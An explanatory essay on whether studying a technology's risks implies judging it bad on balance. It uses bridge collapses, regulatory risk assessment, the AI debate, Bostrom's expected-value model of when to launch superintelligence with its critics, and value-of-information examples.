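# Does attention to a technology's risks imply that the technology is bad on balance?

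## What is the difference between studying a technology's risks and judging the technology?

People who study a technology's dangers, or warn the public about them, often get a reputation for opposing it. This has happened with nuclear power, genetic engineering and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence (AI). Whether they deserve the reputation depends on how finding out what could go wrong with a technology relates to deciding whether it is good overall, counting its benefits as well.

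Henry Petroski, who taught civil engineering and history at Duke University, spent much of his career writing about structures that fell down, yet he ranked the long-span suspension bridge among the greatest triumphs of American engineering. In the same HistoryNet interview, he defined engineering as "the avoidance of failure". He told Faith & Leadership that he studied collapses because they reveal a bridge's weak points, whereas engineers learn little from a bridge that stands except that it stands. He also thought that success makes engineers careless. A major bridge fails about every 30 years, roughly the length of an engineer's career, and between failures engineers start to believe they have figured it out and may inspect less often, though Petroski admitted that nobody has a good predictive model of the pattern. If he was right, worrying about collapse helps prevent it.

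### Risk, and what people do about it

A risk is the possibility of a harmful outcome. Where possible, people measure it by the outcome's probability and severity. The word has both loose and technical uses, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists five technical ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). In the sense now standard in many disciplines, a risk is a probability multiplied by a measure of severity, and the calculation doesn't include benefits. For example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that would kill 200 people is a risk of 0.2 deaths a year.

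In one sense, something can also be a real risk even if it turns out to have been impossible. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic bomb, which some people at the time feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because, given what was known then, there was some chance it would happen. Everyday usage is different. Hansson notes that someone who wonders whether a harmless grass snake is poisonous is uncertain but runs no risk. Bostrom's usage suits decisions better, and it implies that a person can be right to investigate a danger that never existed.

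Attention to risk covers research, funding, speech and policy work on what could go wrong. Mitigation means making a harm less likely or less severe. An overall verdict is a judgement of whether a technology, or a decision about it, is good or bad, considering both benefits and harms. People often reach it by comparing expected values, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. Any such verdict needs a baseline, meaning what would happen without the technology, including the harms that would continue.

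On March 26, 2024, the containership Dali lost power in Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six construction workers. The federal accident investigator, NTSB (2025), later calculated that the bridge's risk had been almost 30 times the threshold that the association of state highway officials considers acceptable for critical bridges. The association had published the method in 1991 and recommended it for existing bridges, but the bridge's owner had never done the calculation. The investigators listed 68 more bridges in 19 states that lacked a current assessment, and said this did not mean the bridges would fall. They asked the owners to do the calculation and, if the risk was too high, to plan how to reduce it, which might mean stronger structures or changes in operations.

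Maryland responded to the collapse by paying attention to the risk and building another bridge, with protection meant to make a ship strike on its piers less likely. The replacement will have a longer main span to accommodate today's larger ships, and protective fenders bigger than a football field. The Maryland Transportation Authority expects it to cost $4.3 to $5.2 billion and open in late 2030. That is more expensive and later than it first forecast, which it attributes to the cost of materials and the pier protection. By October 1, 2026, according to the authority's *Progress Dashboard*, builders had finished 55% of the permanent piles for the south pylon and 26% for the north. The same piles support the bridge and its fenders. The baseline for comparison is having no bridge, which has meant longer commutes and financial strain for the Baltimore region since the collapse.

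Regulators draw the same distinction when they separate risk assessment from risk management. In the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a committee advising US agencies on toxic chemicals described risk assessment as using the available facts to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. Risk management is the choice of what to do, which also involves engineering, economics, politics and social concerns. The committee did not think the two were perfectly separable, because assessors must choose how to fill gaps in the data, and those choices can involve policy as well as science. It therefore told agencies to keep the two jobs distinct in their reasoning but advised against moving them into separate organisations, since assessors and decision-makers need to talk.

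Whether processed meat causes cancer, how much it raises a person's risk, and whether to eat it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Processed meat is in Group 1 of the World Health Organization's cancer classification, which means there is convincing evidence that it causes cancer in humans. But the groups rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how likely cancer is at a given level of consumption, according to WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026). WHO adds that meat can be part of a healthy diet, and that many national guidelines recommend limiting red and processed meat.

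An existential risk is the extreme case: a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If any risk could settle the verdict by itself, it would surely be this one. Bostrom took up the point in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which he wrote for the Oxford centre of that name. He reported that people who had examined the issue typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, while warning that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement, and he linked most of the biggest risks to future technology. Should humanity then stop technological progress? He answered no, and gave five reasons:

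- Some technologies reduce the risks that come from nature or from other technologies.
- Never developing advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could not realise its potential without it.
- People sometimes have reasons to act other than minimising existential risk.
- An attempt to halt progress would probably fail, and the resulting conflict could raise the risk.
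- Cheaper ways of reducing the risk exist.

These reasons are not equally strong. The second will persuade only someone who regards an unrealised future as a loss on the scale of extinction, and the fourth is a forecast about politics. But they show that a person can think the chance of catastrophe is very high and still want technology to advance. Bostrom did make an exception for some particular technologies, such as biological weapons, which he thought it made good sense to try to stop or delay.

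### A verdict on what?

Bostrom gave a different answer about biological weapons than about technology in general. Many disputes over whether somebody is "for" or "against" a technology arise because people don't specify what they are judging. They may be judging the technology itself, building it now, building it in a certain way, one application of it, or the speed of its development.

In the 1930s some engineers objected that the planned Tacoma Narrows Bridge was too slender. The chief consulting engineer, Leon Moisseiff, used his seniority to overrule them, and the bridge blew down four months after it opened. The engineers were objecting to one design, not to bridges in general. Petroski was likewise criticizing a use of bridges when he called it "insane" that politicians let heavier trucks onto old ones with no apparent thought for the load.

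When to start deploying a technology and how fast to deploy it are also separate questions. A country could start building nuclear reactors today and finish one every ten years, or wait ten years for a better design and then build dozens at once.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, holds different views on AI itself and on how, when and for what purpose it is built. He is enthusiastic about the technology, and told CNN (2023) that AI as capable as humans could bring much better health care and education and new forms of art. Yet Time reported that in March 2023 he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. He wants designers to stop giving machines a fixed objective and instead make them uncertain about what people want, so that they keep learning. He has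 also campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons. The journalist Danny Fortson describes *Slaughterbots*, a short horror film Russell released with the Future of Life Institute in 2017, in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters and members of Congress. On the speed of development, Russell told Time that what matters is whether general-purpose AI arrives before anyone works out how to make it safe, and that this now looked much more likely.

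Someone who had seen only the film would think Russell opposed AI, while someone who had read only his remark about health care might think he was promoting it. Time also reported that he was more optimistic on balance than he had been ten years earlier, partly because governments had become willing to listen to concerns about safety.

### The inference and its three versions

Set out as an argument, the disputed inference looks like this:

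1. Someone draws attention to a serious risk of a technology.
2. Drawing attention to a serious risk counts against the technology.
3. So what this person is doing counts against the technology.

The phrase "counts against" can mean that the risk shows the technology is bad, that the speaker must think it is bad, or that the speaker's work will damage it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

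In **the logical version**, a serious risk entails a negative verdict. This is a claim about technologies, so the speaker's opinions and motives don't affect it. One technology that carries a serious risk and is still good on balance would refute it. The definitions already cast doubt on it, because a risk is a fact about possible harm, while a verdict also depends on benefits and on the baseline. Inferring the verdict from the risk therefore requires a further premise about how the possible harm compares with the benefits and the baseline.

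**The evidential version** is that talking about a technology's risks shows that the speaker thinks it is bad on balance. For example, in a 2023 manifesto quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and against life, and listed "existential risk", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth" among its names. His list puts "de-growth", which is a position against something, alongside "risk management", which is a job that most large companies pay people to do. A commentator in Fortune (2023), who shared much of Andreessen's optimism, objected that ideas such as risk management do not necessarily rule out technological ambition and can help define how to pursue it. People who use hostile labels such as "doomer" and "Luddite" are often making the same guess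 about what a speaker thinks.

Petroski and Russell don't fit this version, but two people cannot refute a claim about what is usually true. Refuting it would take evidence that people who talk about a technology's risks are no more likely to reject the technology than equally informed people who don't. Talking about risks can also be some evidence of opposition without revealing it. Suppose that a fifth of the people who know a technology well oppose it, and that opponents are twice as likely as supporters to speak about its risks. Then a third of those who speak about risks are opponents. Hearing one of these people raise a risk should increase a listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker is an opponent from a fifth to a third, but the speaker would still probably be a supporter.

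Guessing that people who raise a risk have judged the technology bad can do damage even when the guess is correct. In the US debate over a supersonic airliner, opponents charged that engine emissions could cause skin cancer by upsetting the atmosphere's natural filtering of radiation. Business Week's *The Debate Over Assessing Technology* (1972) recounts that the charge lost much of its credibility because it came from opponents. Their opposition gave Congress no evidence about whether the chemistry was right.

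**The causal version** is that attention to risk harms the technology, whatever the speaker thinks of it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, made this argument in January 2026, when TechSpot reported his complaint that pessimistic messages were "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". A few months later, he granted that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help, but said their predictions will backfire (Ma 2026). He thus dropped the evidential version but kept the causal one. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that Huang has a vested interest, because he can sell more chips if AI grows with fewer restrictions. That is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't mean he is wrong.

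The complaint is older than AI. When Congress was planning an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, a vice-president of Bell Labs told Business Week that by assessing innovations as they emerged, one "could only be sure to restrain technical progress". Joseph Coates of the National Science Foundation expected businessmen to panic and hear "technology arrestment", but he thought that stopping a project already under way was the least likely result. Both sides could cite the Alaska pipeline, where a study of environmental impact had just delayed construction by two years. The pipeline company expected to pay the study's $9 million cost.

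A delay is a harm only if the thing delayed was worth having, so anyone who makes this complaint already assumes that the technology is good on balance. The causal version therefore cannot show that a technology is bad. If it is true, it shows only that warnings do harm. It would be refuted by evidence that technologies which attracted more scrutiny did at least as well as comparable ones which attracted less. The Key Bridge is one case that counts against it. Investigators concluded that an assessment would have shown the bridge's owner the danger and given it the information to reduce the risk before the Dali struck.

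## Does a serious risk make a technology bad on balance?

According to the logical version of the inference, a technology with a serious risk must be bad on balance. Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of turning out well, which is worth +100, and a 20% chance of turning out badly, which is worth −300. The units could be lives, money or anything else that people can add up. The technology's expected value is then:

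0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−300) = 80 − 60 = +20

A one-in-five chance of losing three times the hoped-for gain is a risk most people would call serious. But if the gain is +100 and the loss is −300, the expected value is still positive, at 80 − 60 = +20. If the gain were only +50, the risk would be the same, but the expected value would be 40 − 60 = −20. The logical version of the claim fails because the risk alone can't settle whether a technology is good or bad on balance.

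The risk still matters a great deal. If p is the probability of the bad outcome, the expected value of the original technology is 100 − 400p, which is negative when p is above 25%. Two people who agreed about everything else would reach opposite verdicts if one put p at 20% and the other put it at 30%.

### The baseline

Those calculations assume that going without the technology is worth 0. Suppose instead that the technology would cure a disease, and that going without it is worth −30 because the disease would continue to do harm. The technology's expected value is still +20, but that is now 50 better than going without it, instead of 20. The technology remains the better choice until the chance of the bad outcome reaches 32.5%.

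| Chance of the bad outcome | Expected value | Against a baseline of 0 | Against a baseline of −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +60 | 60 better | 90 better |
| 20% | +20 | 20 better | 50 better |
| 25% | 0 | no difference | 30 better |
| 30% | −20 | 20 worse | 10 better |
| 35% | −40 | 40 worse | 10 worse |

At 30%, people should still choose the technology despite its negative expected value, because they can expect to be even worse off without it. If doctors already had a treatment worth +40, however, the new technology would be the wrong choice even with a positive expected value of +20.

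All of this assumes that expected value is the right guide. Some people reject it when the bad outcome is a catastrophe, and they might turn down a technology even if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Human extinction is about as bad as outcomes get, so it is a hard test for this way of reasoning. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applied the reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Other writers had compared building it to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation carries a much higher chance of immediate death, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better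 health.

The main difference between the two comparisons is the baseline. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette walks away unharmed, whereas a patient who declines the surgery soon dies of heart disease. Bostrom thinks humanity is in the patient's position. In response to the title of AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone else now alive will die within decades.

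His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. It works as follows:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. This is global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, minus the median age of a little over 30, rounded to a convenient number.
2. With it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. When that chance stays constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by it, or about 1,400 years.
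3. The launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, which leaves them with zero years.

Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The general version allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Expected life, adjusted for quality, is then q₀/m₀ without superintelligence and (1 − x) · q₁/m₁ with it. Launching gives the larger number if

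x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

If life after the launch were both longer and twice as good, the cut-off would rise to 98.6%. If people could expect only 60 more years instead of 1,400, and those years were no better than now, the cut-off would fall to 33%.

In Bostrom's simple model, 97% is only the level of risk below which launching would raise life expectancy, given the model's assumptions. A reader took the figure to mean that the model makes such a risk acceptable, and Bostrom replied that this would be a misleading way to put it.

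One of those assumptions is that only people now alive count. Bostrom calls this a "person-affecting" perspective, and contrasts it with an impersonal one that also counts everyone who might be born later. In his model, extinction deprives about eight billion people of the rest of their lives, and the absence of later generations adds no further loss. He left the impersonal analysis for future work.

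### When waiting pays

A real decision-maker could also launch later. Bostrom next supposes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk today is p₀ and the continuous rate of progress is r, a launch after t years has a risk of p₀e^(−rt). Waiting makes the launch safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Expected remaining life is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

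(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and the best delay is therefore

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk is already below that level, the best delay is zero.

For example, suppose a technology carries a 20% risk of killing everyone at launch, and safety work shrinks that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, to 18%. About 2.5% of people would die during that year, but each of them had only an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, so the wait also lowers the average person's chance of survival by about 2 points. These effects almost cancel, and the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of safety work removes 5 points, and the best delay is more than nine years.

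Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the discussion forum LessWrong. These are some of the best delays from that version:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
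| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when the risk is high and safety improves slowly. Waiting is pointless if safety never improves, and if it improves very fast, the wait is short.

The top row looks reckless, and it depends on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as much as next year, though many people care less about the distant future. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually, the best choice for a 50% risk with no safety progress changes from "launch now" to "never". Adding the same discount to the simple inequality lowers its cut-off from 97% to about 44%. People may also care more about avoiding an early death than about adding years to an already long life. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Allowing for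 this preference lengthens the best delays, while assuming a better quality of life after the launch usually shortens them.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be superintelligent, because researchers can then test the system itself. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, at 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is often 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured.

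The best time to launch superintelligence also depends on the baseline. In one scenario with an 80% risk, the best pause would grow from 6 years to 18 if anti-ageing medicine arrived without superintelligence and cut the death rate to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch. With a lower discount rate, it would be 34 years. A LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom had admitted how much such medicine would change his results without estimating how likely it was. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favour waiting longer, but said it had been slow so far and gave no probability.

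### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that one should weigh the pros and cons of any action. But he finds the push to accelerate AI abhorrent and objects to what Bostrom counted as a pro or a con.

His main complaint is that the model ignores future generations. This is an odd omission for Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to persuade people that the far future matters. In the Future of Humanity Institute's FAQ, Bostrom supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which would allow ten million billion future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. (The FAQ says ten billion, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) If these future lives count fully, even a small reduction in the risk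 saves far more lives in expectation than are lost during a delay of a few decades.

Even a much weaker concern for the future changes the results. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt Bostrom's model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best time to launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. People alive today would still expect to live for 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. None of the cases in Bostrom's table still favoured an immediate launch.

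Bostrom told LessWrong readers that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought its implications were worth working out because it might be one part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. The critic seems right, and the 10% test shows how much this distinction matters.

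Machines that replaced humanity, however, might build a civilisation of their own. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this possibility to distinguish the argument for delaying AI from the argument for stopping an asteroid, which would destroy both everyone alive and any chance of a later civilisation. Bostrom likewise writes in his FAQ that replacement by intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be if their lives were much worse than ours. How much the future adds to the case for delay therefore depends partly on whether one would value such successors.

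Consent is another problem, because a patient can refuse surgery but most people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds one, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Jan Kulveit argued on LessWrong that, in the surgery comparison, a utilitarian planner makes the patient's decision. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever ought to make it.

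That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison still fails because humanity is not a single patient. By Bostrom's own account, people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Any launch date will therefore expose some people to more risk than is good for them so that others can benefit.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He guesses that the average person, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this. A LessWrong commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, didn't consider extinction uniquely bad. But someone can hold that view and still refuse to risk extinction for a longer life.

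Another commenter noticed that the model makes no distinction between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die while the other 3% get 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to prefer it, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same, and that the lottery would produce very unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the model's mathematical inequality doesn't include.

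The result also depends on the assumed lifespan. One commenter suspected that Bostrom had chosen 1,400 years to make the tables interesting, because a million years would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom admitted that he had picked the figure "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate a point, but added that in his fuller models, which include discounting, even a billion-year lifespan wouldn't always favour launching immediately. The simple inequality supports this, since with a 3% discount, raising the lifespan from 1,400 years to a billion moves the cut-off only from 44% to 45%. Shortening the lifespan to 60 years has a much larger effect, lowering the cut-off to about 15%.

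The number of people who get the longer life also matters. A sceptical commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would. Average life expectancy would then hardly change, and the highest risk worth taking would be around one in 80,000. So the case for accepting a very high risk requires a huge improvement in the length or quality of life for a large share of humanity.

The model gives a failed launch a value of zero. A commenter objected that some failures could be worse than death, for example if a powerful few used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk, as a loss of −300 does in the worked example.

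Bostrom wrote that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström suspects a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Kulveit expected others to use the paper this way, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

These objections concern whose lives count, who gets to decide, and how good the good outcome would be, so none of them relies on the size of the risk alone. Someone who accepts all of them could conclude that building superintelligence soon would be a terrible mistake, but that conclusion would rest on several premises besides the risk.

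### Should technological progress stop?

In the Future of Humanity Institute's FAQ, Bostrom gave five reasons for not stopping technological progress. Three concern the value of technology. The other two are that a halt would probably fail and that cheaper measures exist, and both could be true even if technology were bad on balance.

The first reason, that some technologies reduce other existential risks, adds little when those risks are natural. Bostrom himself says that humanity's long survival suggests natural hazards pose only a small risk over a couple of centuries, and that mapping more of the large asteroids would reduce existential risk very slightly. Protection against other technologies could matter far more. For instance, a superintelligence might help counter new bioweapons.

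Whether a technology's ability to reduce other risks justifies building it depends on the size of the risks. Suppose a technology would end all other existential risks but had a one-off 10% chance of causing extinction itself. If the other risks amount to 0.1% a year, they add up to about 5% over 50 years, and accepting a 10% risk to avoid them would be a bad trade. If they amount to 1% a year, they add up to almost 40%, and the trade looks good, unless waiting would make the launch safer. That some technologies reduce risk is therefore a good argument against stopping all of them, but it isn't enough to show that any particular one is worth having.

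Bostrom also counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, and he compares such outcomes to a lifetime prison sentence. This is a reason not to stop forever, but it is almost no reason to avoid a delay. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years, a century's pause is one ten-millionth of that time. Someone who values the long future as highly as the FAQ does should accept the pause if it lowered existential risk by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom had similarly shown in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best from an impersonal perspective if they made extinction less likely.

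The remaining worry is that a temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom suggests this might happen because each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may have their own reasons to put it off a little longer, especially if they are neither old nor ill. But few people seem to want a permanent halt. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a global ban with no end date, appear to favour building superintelligence eventually.

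Almost everyone would agree with the third reason, that minimising existential risk isn't the only thing that matters. Bostrom's 2026 paper, for example, counts present-day deaths and sets the far future aside. How much weight this reason carries depends on how much one cares about future generations. The FAQ proposes "maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom says that the rule isn't absolute, but that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. A reader who accepts that will find few other reasons as strong.

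The 2026 paper expands on Bostrom's forecast that a halt would fail and might raise the risk, listing over a dozen ways that a pause on AI could backfire. Developers might move to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security might shift the work to the military. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden once the pause ends. Enforcement might require a powerful apparatus of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

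He calls these possibilities "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. A critic on LessWrong objected that several of them describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. The critic added that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and large data centres should be no harder to control. The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, because controls on AI would have to keep working as the necessary computing power got cheaper.

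The danger also depends on who pauses. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work, since that requires no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban could last much longer and is more likely to become permanent. He also admits that calls for a pause might do some good even if they fail, for example by attracting more funding for safety. His forecast is a good reason to be careful about how one stops a technology, but it doesn't show that nobody should ever try, as his exception for biological weapons implies.

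One of the FAQ's examples of a cheaper way to reduce existential risk is a buried refuge with supplies for a decade, where a small population could survive a pandemic or a nuclear winter. Bostrom offers it only as an illustration, and admits that knowledge of which measures work best is "very limited" because researchers had scarcely studied the subject. With so little knowledge, it is hard to see how he could be confident that the alternatives are cheaper. This lack of knowledge also explains why he named research into existential risks and possible countermeasures as a strong candidate for the most cost-effective measure.

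## Why study the risks of a technology you expect to do more good than harm?

The technology in the earlier example has an 80% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 300 units of harm. The expected good is therefore 80 and the expected harm 60, which leaves +20. These totals don't measure how much anyone's work would change them, so the larger expected benefit isn't enough reason to work on the benefits instead of the risks.

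Suppose a team can spend the next year on safety, which would cut the chance of the bad outcome from 20% to 10%, or on performance, which would raise the benefit by a tenth. The expected value would become:

- With safety work: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, a gain of 40
- With performance work: 0.8 × 110 − 0.2 × 300 = 28, a gain of 8

The year of safety work does five times as much good, even though the team thought all along that the technology was worth having. Economists use the term "marginal value" for the value that one more unit of something adds. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the AI executive Dario Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots but gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes.

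The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets halving the risk against raising the benefit by only 10%. Raising the benefit by half would also add 40, and cutting the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would add only 8. With these numbers, equal proportional changes are worth the same, so the argument for safety work depends on whether it is easier to halve the risk than to raise the benefit by half.

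Progress on a risk may well be easier if few people have worked on it. Suppose 1,000 people work on a technology's benefits and 10 on its risk, and each doubling of either group adds 40 units of value. Ten more people would add 40 units by working on the risk but only about 0.6 by working on the benefits, because they would enlarge that group by just 1%. The advantage would disappear once 1,000 people worked on each. So a person could reasonably spend ten years on a technology's dangers and the next ten on its uses without changing their mind about its overall value.

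### What is a study worth?

Knowing about a danger makes people safer only if someone acts on that knowledge. Decision analysts use "value of information" to mean how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before deciding. For people who care only about expected amounts, the usual measure is the expected gain in money. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer's 1959 work for this measure. For more cautious people, one alternative is the highest price they should be willing to pay for the information.

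Imagine a perfect study that would reveal in advance whether the example technology will turn out well. Its value works out as follows:

1. Without the study, the best choice is to launch, which has an expected value of 20.
2. With the study, there is an 80% chance of good news, after which people launch and get +100. There is a 20% chance of bad news, after which they cancel and get 0. The expected value is 80.
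3. The study is therefore worth 80 − 20 = 60.

Now suppose the launch will go ahead whatever anyone learns, and nobody can make it safer. The risk is as large as before, but the expected value is 20 with or without the study, so the study is worth 0.

Finally, suppose the launch is still certain, but engineers have a fix that costs 10 and reduces the loss of 300 to 50. If they always apply it, the expected value rises from 20 to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−60) = 60. If they can learn from a study when the fix is needed, they can skip it in the good cases, and the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−60) = 68.

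| What people can do about the danger | Expected value without the study | Expected value with the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Cancel the launch | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Apply the fix | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| Cancel the launch or apply the fix | 60 | 80 | 20 |

When the launch is certain, having the fix adds 40, and knowing when to use it adds only 8 more. (If the same research also discovered the fix, it would be worth the full 48.) A fix with little downside can even make a study less valuable. If people can cancel the launch, adding the fix lowers the study's value from 60 to 20, because they can now protect themselves without knowing what will happen. Similarly, drivers wear a seat belt on every journey instead of trying to predict which one will end in a crash.

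Attention to risk is therefore valuable because people can respond by cancelling, redesigning or delaying a technology, or by adding protection. If nobody can or will do any of these, even flawless research with frightening findings won't help with the decision.

No real study is perfect, and in a lecture at MIT, Richard de Neufville presents the value of perfect information as an upper bound on what a study is worth. Suppose a test catches 80% of bad technologies and raises a false alarm about 10% of good ones. People would launch after an all-clear and cancel after an alarm, which would raise the expected value from 20 to 60, so the test is worth 40. A test that caught only half of the bad technologies and raised alarms about 40% of the good ones would be worth nothing, because launching would still have a slightly positive expected value after an alarm and people would ignore the result.

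Experts can also miss flaws in their own analysis. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, observes that when experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance of a crucial flaw in their calculation may be much higher. Suppose they put the risk at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that they made a serious mistake, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if they did, the risk is really about one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible mistake, so a second team should probably check the first team's reasoning before anyone refines the estimate.

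The value of a study also depends on what a person believes beforehand. If people can cancel the launch and have no fix, the perfect study is worth these amounts:

| Believed chance of the bad outcome | Choice without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch | 3 |
| 5% | Launch | 15 |
| 20% | Launch | 60 |
| 25% | Either | 75 |
| 50% | Cancel | 50 |
| 90% | Cancel | 10 |

The study is worth most to someone who is undecided. It is worth 60 to a supporter who puts the risk at 20%, but only 10 to an opponent who puts it at 90%, because the opponent already expects to reject the technology and, by their own estimate, is probably right to. An opponent might still fund research to persuade others, but someone who wants the answer for their own use has more reason to fund it if they are in doubt than if they are firmly against the technology. These figures don't yet subtract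 the cost of the study or any benefits people miss while they wait for it.

### Amodei's case for working on risks

Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that does a lot of research on making AI less dangerous. He thinks most people underestimate how radical AI's benefits could be, and he opened *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he and his company had said so little about those benefits.

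His first reason is to "maximize leverage". He argues that powerful market forces are driving the basic development of AI and will bring many of its benefits unless the risks "derail everything", while people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are. This is the argument about marginal value, with the market in place of the 1,000 people already working on the benefits.

Amodei's other reasons for saying little about the benefits are about how he would sound. An AI company that constantly talks up AI can come across as a propagandist, or as trying to distract people from the downsides. He dislikes it when company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks a science-fiction tone makes people take the benefits less seriously. These are sensible reasons for a chief executive, but only the argument about leverage would also give a university researcher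 a reason to study the risks.

That argument is most convincing for products that companies already know how to sell, and weaker for some other benefits. Amodei says markets will deliver "many (not all)" of the benefits, and his essay includes counterexamples. He thinks regulation or misplaced fears have greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators. He also points out that scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the immune system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. With many more talented researchers, he believes, such discoveries could come at ten or more times the current rate. If he is right, people who work on the benefits of biology also have plenty of leverage.

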